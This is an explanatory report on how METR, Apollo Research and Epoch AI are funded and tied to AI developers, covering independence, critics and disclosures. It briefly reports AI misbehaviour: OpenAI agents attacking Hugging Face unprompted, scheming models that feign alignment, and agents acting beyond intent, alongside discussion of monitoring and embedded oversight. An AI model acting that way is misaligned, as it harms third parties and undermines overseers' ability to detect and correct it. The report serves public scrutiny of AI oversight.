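# Funding and community ties of third-party AI evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI

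## What do third-party AI evaluators do, and what does independence mean for them?

Third-party AI evaluators are organizations that test advanced AI models, or check a company's claims about their safety, from outside the company that builds them. Three of the best known are METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. They study models from companies known as frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Very little of what happens inside these companies reaches the public, so lawmakers, investors and journalists who want to know how dangerous a new model is often rely on one of these small organizations. How far they can rely on an evaluator depends partly on its technical skill, but also on who funds it, which companies give it access, whom its staff know, and what they believed about AI before they started testing.

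### What an outside evaluation involves

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. To find out whether a model could break into computer networks, for example, testers give it a series of hacking tasks, along with tools such as a web browser and a program for running code, and let it try each task many times. Then they read the transcripts, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a broken tool. The guide *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends running the same tasks on smaller models too, so that testers can plot performance against the computing power used in training and forecast how a larger model will do. It also recommends that developers give outside evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise the model may refuse a task, and the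 tester won't learn whether it could have done it.

Some evaluators also investigate incidents and review the risk reports that developers write about their own models. The field also includes developers' in-house testers, government institutes and academic researchers. Canada's innovation department (ISED) notes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that these groups have different interests and disclose different amounts of information.

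Unlike most inspectors, a third-party AI evaluator usually needs the consent of the developer it evaluates. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators get access either when a developer agrees to an evaluation or when it commissions and pays for one. They argue that in both cases the developer largely controls what the evaluator tests, what it may publish and how readers interpret the results. They work for evaluation organizations and have a stake in how the field develops, but this part of their account is hard to dispute because the models, logs and training data belong to the developers.

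In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated R&D, meaning AI systems that do a growing share of AI research. METR received a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which gave outside readers a reason to worry about how well the company's warning system was working.

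Various groups read these documents. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 on incidents involving AI agents, according to METR's list of updates. Companies read the reports to learn about their own models. State legislators have begun to write outside assessment into law. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois statute that will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028.

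### The three organizations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and was becoming a separate nonprofit by December 2023. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether their developers, in METR's words, "are on track to lose control of them". Most of its work has measured what agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR also prototyped a scheme under which developers strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities rise. Many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea, so METR now sometimes reviews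 companies against a kind of policy it helped to invent. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free.

Apollo Research started in 2023 with a narrower subject. It said in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it focused on deceptive alignment, now more often called scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. Such a model is hard to detect because it would behave well in the tests designed to catch it. Partly for this reason, Apollo now argues that testing a finished model will not be enough. It wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", which examine intermediate versions of the model, the environments and reward signals that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs during training. Apollo intends to perform these assessments itself, so it has an interest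 in the conclusion, though the argument may well be right. Anyone who acts on it will need far more from the developer than access to the finished model.

Epoch AI, founded in 2022, mainly builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models, and tracks trends such as the cost of AI development, the energy that training requires and the construction of data centres. Risk assessment is not its main work, and it is grouped with METR and Apollo Research mostly because the same people read all three. Its best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems that it developed with OpenAI. It also does work for developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. On its *Funders* page, Epoch says that it is "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world, that its staff disagree about this, and that it makes no policy recommendations.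 Its ties still matter because people, including some who have never heard of Epoch, use its figures on the speed of AI progress in arguments about risk, even though Epoch itself doesn't judge whether a model is safe.

### Two senses of independence

Financial auditors have long distinguished two kinds of independence, and the distinction applies fairly well to AI evaluators. An evaluator has *independence in fact* if its interests and ties do not alter its judgement. It has *independence in appearance* if a reasonable outsider who knew about all those ties would still trust its judgement. Nobody can directly observe independence in fact, and even the evaluator may be wrong about it, since people are not good at noticing their own bias. Rules can address independence in appearance, however, by forbidding some ties and requiring disclosure of others.

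A *conflict of interest* is any tie or interest that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator paid by a developer might judge fairly and still warrant scrutiny, while one with no financial ties might slant its findings to please a friend. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict of interest therefore describes its situation without accusing it of bias.

The AI developer Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Equity and income are a good place to start because they are the easiest ties to check. But an evaluator can depend on others in at least four ways: money, access, personal and career ties, and shared belief.

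Each of these can bias the evaluator's choice of question, the result, or how the evaluator reports it. Bias in the choice of question or in the reporting is probably more common than a fudged score, which is what people who suspect bias tend to picture. It is also harder to catch, because every published number can be correct while the overall picture is lopsided.

**Money** is the familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that hopes to keep a client has a reason to pick tests the client will pass, settle doubtful scores in the client's favour and put bad news in an appendix. Donors can similarly influence a nonprofit that has no clients. If a foundation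 gives money because it fears a catastrophe, the evaluator may feel that a run of reassuring results would hurt its chances of another grant.

**Access** can make an evaluator dependent on a developer even when no money changes hands. METR charges Anthropic nothing, but it cannot assess Anthropic's models and internal practices without Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic could stop cooperating. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers withholding details about their models and leaving evaluators very little time. An evaluator cannot ask questions about a system it has not seen, and a short test may miss an ability that a longer one would have found. Dependence on access can also limit what evaluators publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk,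 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the document, but readers still have to take a good part of the reasoning on trust.

**Personal and career ties** are harder to identify because often no contract records them. An evaluator's employee may have worked at a developer, hope to work at one, or have a friend or spouse there. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company, meaning that they take no part in evaluating it. This may not address an employee's wish to avoid embarrassing a former colleague, which could lead them to drop an awkward line of inquiry or to write "some concerns" where a stranger would have written "failed".

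**Shared belief** is the most contested of the four. METR starts from the premises that AI systems will probably be able to do most of what humans can do eventually, and that humanity could lose control of them. Apollo Research describes its goal as reducing or preventing the development of AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks. People who think such risks are remote will say that these premises determine in advance what gets measured. Kalkar and colleagues make the related complaint that outside evaluation as a whole has concentrated on catastrophic risks from the models themselves and neglected the everyday harms that appear once businesses and public bodies use the models. They warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry.

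Most people who study a danger took it up because they thought it was real, and nobody holds this against volcanologists. The comparison with AI evaluators is limited, though, because everyone agrees that volcanoes erupt, while the size of the risk from AI is a question that evaluators are supposed to help settle.

These dependences can push in different directions. An evaluator that relies on a developer for money or access has a reason to reassure the public, but it also has a reason to alarm them if it is convinced that AI is dangerous. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out. An evaluator could choose its questions out of worry about catastrophe and then soften its wording out of deference to the company, so that both the questions and the wording are biased.

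Much of the argument over shared belief concerns people in effective altruism and the AI safety community. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can per dollar or hour, and it was an early source of money and staff for work on AI risk. The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders and institutes concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. The two overlap, although many people in the AI safety community do not call themselves effective altruists. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a major funder in both. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it is Epoch AI's largest listed donor.

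### The pledges of September 2026

Few people outside the field paid attention to this until a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. METR took part in the investigation. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. The first of its three steps was for every frontier developer to give a team of *embedded evaluators* ongoing access much like an employee's. These outsiders would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei pointed to bank supervision, where regulators sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and named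 METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. The later steps were coordination among developers in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Amodei called embedded evaluation the key to verifying any such promises and immediately committed Anthropic to it.

Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out this line as the most telling in the essay.

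Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and reports that two of Amodei's fiercest competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, responded favourably. OpenAI made a similar pledge that month. By October 19 it had still published no plan for bringing evaluators in, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic moved faster, announcing a deal with Accenture on September 18. It conceded in the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

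On September 29 the idea reached the White House. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
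2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing from outside;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so the companies are free to choose their own evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, said it made self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI safety failures. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named, had begun to receive employee-like access, making METR the first nonprofit embedded at Anthropic. The following month, Amodei's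 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law.

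## Who doubts these evaluators, and what do they suspect?

Amodei named METR in his essay of September 12, 2026, and by September 16 Trump officials, the New York Post and at least one AI blogger had criticized METR or the movement its critics associate it with. Some critics suspect that evaluators belong to a movement that exaggerates the danger from AI. Others think evaluators are too close to the developers to check them. Some people who are worried about AI fear that even honest outside reviews give companies an excuse to carry on as before. Evidence against one of these suspicions may not address the others.

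### The charge of exaggeration

The Trump administration mostly attacked effective altruism (EA), and its criticism extended to evaluators. On September 14, Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, calls the organizations linked to EA the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argues that they are pushing for regulation that would handicap the United States against its competitors.

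Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A pro-AI meme campaign also cast effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*).

Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo circulated in the White House the following week, written by a Trump political adviser who works outside it. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranks "shrimp over families", a dig at the movement's interest in animal welfare. The adviser also listed Amodei among the people who built the EA network and called his family's links to it "The Anthropic knot". Amodei says he isn't a member.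 A Democratic donor was also hostile to EA, telling Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit", though this donor had money in an AI company.

METR got its own share of this. Barrabi (2026), in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, told readers of the New York Post that METR claims to be fully independent but traces its roots directly to key figures in EA. A more developed version of the charge is in Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The foundation, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, describes a loop:

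1. AI companies commission evaluations.
2. Safety organizations find alarming incidents and interpret them for the public.
3. Philanthropists subsidize journalists who cover the risks.
4. The resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators and regulators more power.

On this account, the people who define the danger end up as its official referees.

Trump supporters are not the only people who suspect something like this. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, attacks METR's brief about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model for concluding that real validation needs deep access to a company's internal systems. The post argues that METR presented an old, well-understood kind of failure as new, urgent and invisible from outside, and that this conveniently justifies a permanent role for an evaluator with access.

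Much of the September material concerns effective altruists' views on immigration, pronouns and shrimp welfare, which have no bearing on whether METR can measure what an AI agent does. The argument about incentives is better. People who join an evaluator because they fear AI get to choose what it measures, and their organization becomes more important as other people grow more afraid. If this biases their work, it should lead them to overstate danger. They would publish frightening results prominently and reassuring ones quietly or late, describe ambiguous behaviour in the most sinister terms available, and often conclude that the world needs more evaluation.

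The theory does not easily explain bad news that the companies announce themselves. In the week of the attacks, OpenAI disclosed six further safety incidents that it had identified, and evaluators' zeal is a poor explanation for those. Foundation for Freedom Online can answer that the companies are part of the loop too, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. That seems plausible, but the motives of critics and evaluators don't determine whether the criticism is right.

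### The charge of closeness

Some White House officials and AI executives see the existing safety and benchmarking groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics have singled out people at METR for their links to both EA and the companies they would be policing.

Even so, the White House was not keen on stricter outsiders and preferred that the industry find ways to police itself. One official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds". Two weeks later, the White House Accord gave an outside evaluator a formal place in its layers of control. By then the administration no longer objected to outside evaluation, whatever it thought of the organizations most likely to do it.

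The blogger Gyges (2026) states this suspicion most fully in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the question with a flat no. Gyges raised three main objections a month before METR's embedded team began work at Anthropic.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges commends METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would count as conflicted, as would one whose bosses had a similar history with the client's management. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from Anthropic altogether by that standard, and suggests that if METR disagrees, it could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest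 in public. Gyges also considers METR's free use of developers' models a financial tie, along with the Anthropic shares held by donors whose money may have reached METR indirectly.

Gyges calls the proposal a "fig leaf" and argues that METR, even if it were perfectly independent, is too small to keep a record of what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands.

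METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice", whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors, who work for the government. Gyges points out that Anthropic could have given an established auditor enforceable powers by contract. Gyges adds that when societies let an industry regulate itself, it is usually because government rules would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games, whose makers don't claim that their products might end humanity.

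Gyges considers the ties the most serious objection and the lack of authority the least serious. The reverse order is more convincing. METR can hire more people and keep Anthropic's friends off the Anthropic work, but even a large staff who knew no one at Anthropic would still have access only as long as Anthropic allowed it.

One example is METR's lightweight review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on whether Anthropic's models might misbehave when the stakes are high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led the reviewers to make minor changes but not to change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. This is reassuring about that review,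 but readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic vetoed, and an evaluator who knows about a veto may write more cautiously even if nobody uses it.

Gyges's accusation that Amodei told a "malicious lie" is less well supported. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for placing outsiders inside a company. He did not say that METR would have a regulator's powers, although a casual reader might well think it would.

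If Gyges is right about the ties, METR's work should understate danger, most of all for companies where its staff have friends. If METR is equally hard on every company, that would be some evidence against the suspicion. It would also be some evidence against it if METR is hardest on the company it knows best, although closer access might explain that too, since insiders see more faults.

### The charge of giving cover

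People who take catastrophic risk seriously have a separate worry, often called safety-washing. A company invites a respected outsider to examine something narrow, the outsider reports on it accurately, and the public concludes that someone competent is overseeing the whole company.

METR itself has worried that people took its early work for more than it was. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim that it had "audited anything" or was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had consisted of informal pilots.

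The embedded evaluations of 2026 are much more substantial, but companies still allow evaluators less than they promise. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and their planned work, but insisted that the deal "does not meet Altman's commitment" of September 12 to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI had presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that earlier, stronger pledge, and Mowshowitz thought this looked like a retreat. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

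Henry Papadatos, executive director of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary transparency measures were good, but "it's only based on their goodwill and I don't think that's sufficient". The evaluators partly agree. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is enthusiastic about embedded evaluations but concedes that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

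None of these critics accuses the evaluators of slanting their results. Gyges comes closest to alleging deliberate deception, writing that the choice of METR "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". The others' concerns would remain even if every evaluator were completely fair, because they are about what the company lets evaluators examine and what the public then assumes.

We should therefore expect these evaluators to be silent on some questions. For example, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with access only to the finished model could have tested it carefully and reported honestly, yet had nothing to say about what went wrong. Nor could it have reported on the company's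 own practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model internally.

Evaluators can at least tell readers that evidence is missing, even when they can't reveal what it is. When Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the November assessment of its research speed, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Similarly, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

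### Why opposite errors don't cancel out

An evaluator could exaggerate the danger, or understate it to protect its friends. Being accused of both doesn't show that its estimates are about right.

The two errors would cancel out only if they were the same size, and nobody knows the size of either. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of some accident at 1%. One critic thinks the evaluator's fears may have inflated the figure as much as tenfold, and another thinks its friendships may have shrunk it by as much. For a reader who takes both seriously, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, so the estimate is less informative than it would be under either suspicion alone.

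The two suspected biases may also affect different judgments. Fear of AI would lead evaluators to exaggerate the danger of the technology as a whole, while loyalty to a particular company would lead them to understate its faults. A single report could do both by describing a frightening technology in the hands of an unusually responsible developer. The two distortions would then reinforce each other rather than cancel out, because the more frightening AI seems, the more important it seems that the trustworthy company stays ahead.

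Bass (2026) made roughly this allegation in a post on X two days after Amodei's essay. He argued that organizations around Anthropic are "selling the problem, and then selling the solution", and that METR can't let Anthropic fail because the wealth of METR's funders depends on Anthropic's shares. His claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false if taken literally, because METR takes no money from AI companies. But he was right that a person can consistently suspect an evaluator of both alarmism and favouritism.

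### "Small and close-knit"

Critics noted that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a new board member of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials respond more generally that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

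This is a reasonable but limited answer to the charge of closeness. Someone who can spot what is missing from the records of a training run has quite likely worked at a developer and will have friends there, so the ties could have formed without anyone intending to weaken oversight. They could still do harm, and people might want a second opinion from someone without them. Anyone who makes this defence also more or less accepts Gyges's point about staffing.

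The argument that few people have the skill to evaluate these systems doesn't address the suspicion that evaluators exaggerate the danger, and may even strengthen it. If only a few people can measure the danger, and most of them learned how because they feared it, then hardly anyone who doubts the danger can check their work. The argument also doesn't address the worry that evaluators give companies cover, because even a skilled evaluator can't examine evidence that a company has withheld.

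The supply of skilled people may also be larger than the defence implies. Curi notes that many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many existing tests measure only performance and omit things like how often a model introduces security flaws into software. But he has a competing service to sell, and testing software for a client is quite different from working out whether a model is deceiving its developer. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. They would have the skills and no friendships to protect, but Anthropic seems unlikely to open its training records to a Chinese rival.

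## Who pays METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI?

METR is funded by donations and is the only one of the three organizations that refuses money from AI developers, although Bass claimed that it was on Anthropic's payroll. Apollo Research started with grant funding and charges developers for its work. In January 2026 it became a company with venture investors. Epoch AI gets most of its money from a single foundation and also works for developers, governments and investment firms.

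### METR: donations and free tokens

METR got its first large grant in 2024 from the Audacious Project, through which wealthy donors jointly fund a handful of projects each year. The scheme is housed at TED, the nonprofit behind the TED talks. METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that the scheme had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the policy think tank RAND, and that about $17 million of this would support METR's own work. The scheme's donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, but METR does not say which of them paid for Canary.

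These donors were not known mainly for worrying about AI, and the other grantees that year included Food4Education and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. But in *Canary* (2024), the Audacious Project warned that people could use future AI systems to create chemical and biological weapons, and set the goal that by 2027 any new AI system could undergo rigorous safety tests before its release. Anyone who funded that goal had already accepted that AI needs monitoring. The grant is therefore decent evidence that METR can raise money outside effective altruism, but it won't reassure someone who thinks METR's backers expect AI to be dangerous.

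American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, and the news organization ProPublica publishes the figures. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR took in $13,639,155 in 2024 and spent $8,234,524, about half of it on pay. Contributions supplied 99.7% of the income and investments the rest. METR reported no income from program services, the line for money a charity earns by selling its work. The 2024 figures fit METR's claim that it takes no payment from developers, but they don't prove it, because a company's gift would appear under contributions and the public form omits donors' names.

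METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5,404,631, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. Reserves make it easier for an evaluator to risk displeasing a donor, because it could survive losing that donor's funding.

METR now names many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. It also lists Longview Philanthropy, which pools gifts from many donors, and Dylan Field, who runs the software company Figma. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has recommended METR for grants. METR's list does not include Coefficient Giving.

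METR gives no amounts, however. In *Why donate?*, METR tells donors that it stays independent by relying on "a wide range of independent donors", but outsiders cannot check this without knowing how much each donor gave. One donor on a list of twenty could have given most of the money.

Other records add only a little information. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a commercial database, lists three grants to METR in 2024, from the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest exceeded $4.5 million, about a third of METR's income that year. But the organization named on a grant may not be the one that chose METR. The Alignment Research Center is METR's former parent and may have passed on money that others had given for METR's work. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation runs donor-advised funds, accounts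 from which it makes grants on the donors' advice.

METR used to accept gifts from people who worked at AI companies. It excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding, a high limit for an organization that tests those companies. METR now says it cannot accept any donation made by an employee of a frontier developer or at an employee's direction. Without the second restriction, an employee could give through a donor-advised fund without appearing as the donor. The rule doesn't mention former employees or people who only own shares in a developer.

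Developers give METR free access to their models in the form of tokens, the units of text that companies use to measure and bill for model use. METR describes the quantity as significant but does not say what the tokens are worth. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks, and it lists Britain's AI Security Institute as a supporter.

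### Apollo Research: from grants to investors

Apollo Research started with money from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, which now provides most of Epoch AI's funding. The foundation recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs in June 2023, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In 2024 it recommended another $2,178,700 for general support. Apollo also had an early contract with the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to develop tests for deception, as Apollo Research (2024) reported after its first year.

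Unlike METR, Apollo wants the companies it tests to pay. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It turns down any job where the pay depends on the result. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer can't make Apollo feel indebted with a large gift between contracts. Apollo doesn't say what it charges or how much of its income comes from fees.

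In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Until then it had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles donations for a group that isn't a registered charity itself. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change mainly because more and more customers wanted its research and evaluations, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to serve them at scale. It expects AI safety to become a large market and says it intends to build and shape it.

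The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, joined by investors including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more money than Apollo had set out to raise. Apollo named the investors but did not disclose how much it raised.

The investment is for building products. Apollo Research now offers Watcher, a tool meant to catch dangerous behaviour by AI coding agents before it causes an incident. Apollo is prioritising customers at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, who could easily include developers whose models it evaluates. Its November 2025 rules bar grants and investments from such companies, but that ban does not cover software subscriptions.

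As a precaution when it converted, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and have a special mandate to put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting very rapid AI progress. Apollo's board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so one director in three had this mandate. The share would be the same on a board of six and smaller on a board of four or five. If each director has one vote, the other directors can always outvote the mission directors.

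The new company also bought the intellectual property that Apollo had produced as a charitable project, paying the nonprofit the price set by an outside firm's valuation. Without a fair price, the foundations that had funded the work would in effect have given it to the investors. Apollo says it told its funders from the start that it might convert, and that philanthropy will continue to fund part of its governance work and research.

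### Epoch AI: one large donor and many clients

Of the three, Epoch AI publishes the most detail about its funding. It lists its donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts, so anyone can calculate how much it depends on its largest donor. Coefficient Giving has given it nine grants since June 2022. The smallest was $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, and the largest was $22,732,096 for general support in October 2026.

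- Coefficient Giving's nine grants: $47,845,707
- Seven other donors with stated amounts: $2,211,000
- Total: $50,056,707

Coefficient Giving's share of the total is about 96%. Without the gifts from October 2026, which include the large recent grant, its share would still be 93%.

This is a share of donations, so it leaves out Epoch's contracts. It also leaves out gifts under $70,000 and a Schmidt Sciences grant for a pilot project on unsolved mathematics problems, the only listed donation without an amount. For Coefficient Giving's share to fall to half, the omitted income would have to total about $45.6 million. If contracts made up all of that, the 17 engagements Epoch lists with clients and partners would have to average more than $2.5 million each. That is hard to believe, since the list includes a "small pilot" and a short piece on GPU generations. The 96% is probably too high as a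 share of Epoch's total income, but Coefficient Giving almost certainly provides most of it.

The 17 engagements involve 13 organizations, four of them frontier developers. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and in 2026 Epoch also audited the benchmark's data and built a verifier for its collection of open problems, both with OpenAI. Epoch evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and this year it tested Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. Its only engagement with Anthropic was the small pilot in 2024. The other organizations include the hedge fund Bridgewater, part of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, British and European government bodies, and METR, for which Epoch built a software engineering benchmark.

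Epoch publishes no prices for this work, but says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. Before taking on a partner, it says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the work will be public. It says it makes exceptions on public work, for example when advising governments on sensitive topics. Epoch treats editorial independence as a factor to weigh, which is a looser commitment than a rule against signing without editorial control.

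Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise, giving Epoch more money when its work matters most. This is sensible financial planning, but it gives Epoch a stake in a subject on which it is supposed to provide neutral data. Evidence that AI progress is speeding up is good news for anyone who owns chip stocks, including Epoch. Investors also read Epoch's work, and some of them hire it.

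The problem is mostly one of appearance, since the sums are probably too small to influence anyone's research. Epoch doesn't name its holdings, but if they include Google's parent company, Epoch owns shares in a company whose models it has evaluated, which Anthropic says evaluators should avoid. Many ordinary index funds would create the same problem, and Epoch could fix it by excluding the companies it tests.

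| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | Nonprofit | PBC since January 2026 | Nonprofit |
| **Donors** | Audacious Project (about $17 million), many foundations and individuals | Open Philanthropy ($3.7 million in two grants); some philanthropy continues | Coefficient Giving (96% of donations with stated amounts), seven smaller donors with stated amounts, Schmidt Sciences |
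| **Developer money** | None, but free tokens | Market-rate fees | Contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others |
| **Government money** | UK AI Security Institute; small European AI Office contract | UK AI Safety Institute contract | British and EU bodies |
| **Investors** | None | 50Y and others | None, but Epoch itself owns AI stocks |
| **What it discloses** | Donors' names, few amounts; totals in its tax return | Investors' names; no fees or sum raised | Donors and amounts from $70,000; clients without prices |

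Epoch looks the most dependent of the three partly because it discloses the most. If METR published how much each donor gave, or Apollo published its fees, either might prove to depend heavily on one or two sources. METR's share of the Audacious money was larger than its total income in 2024, although it was presumably meant to last several years. Critics who focus on Epoch's 96% and ignore what the others don't disclose give evaluators a good reason to withhold such figures.

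### Should developers pay their evaluators?

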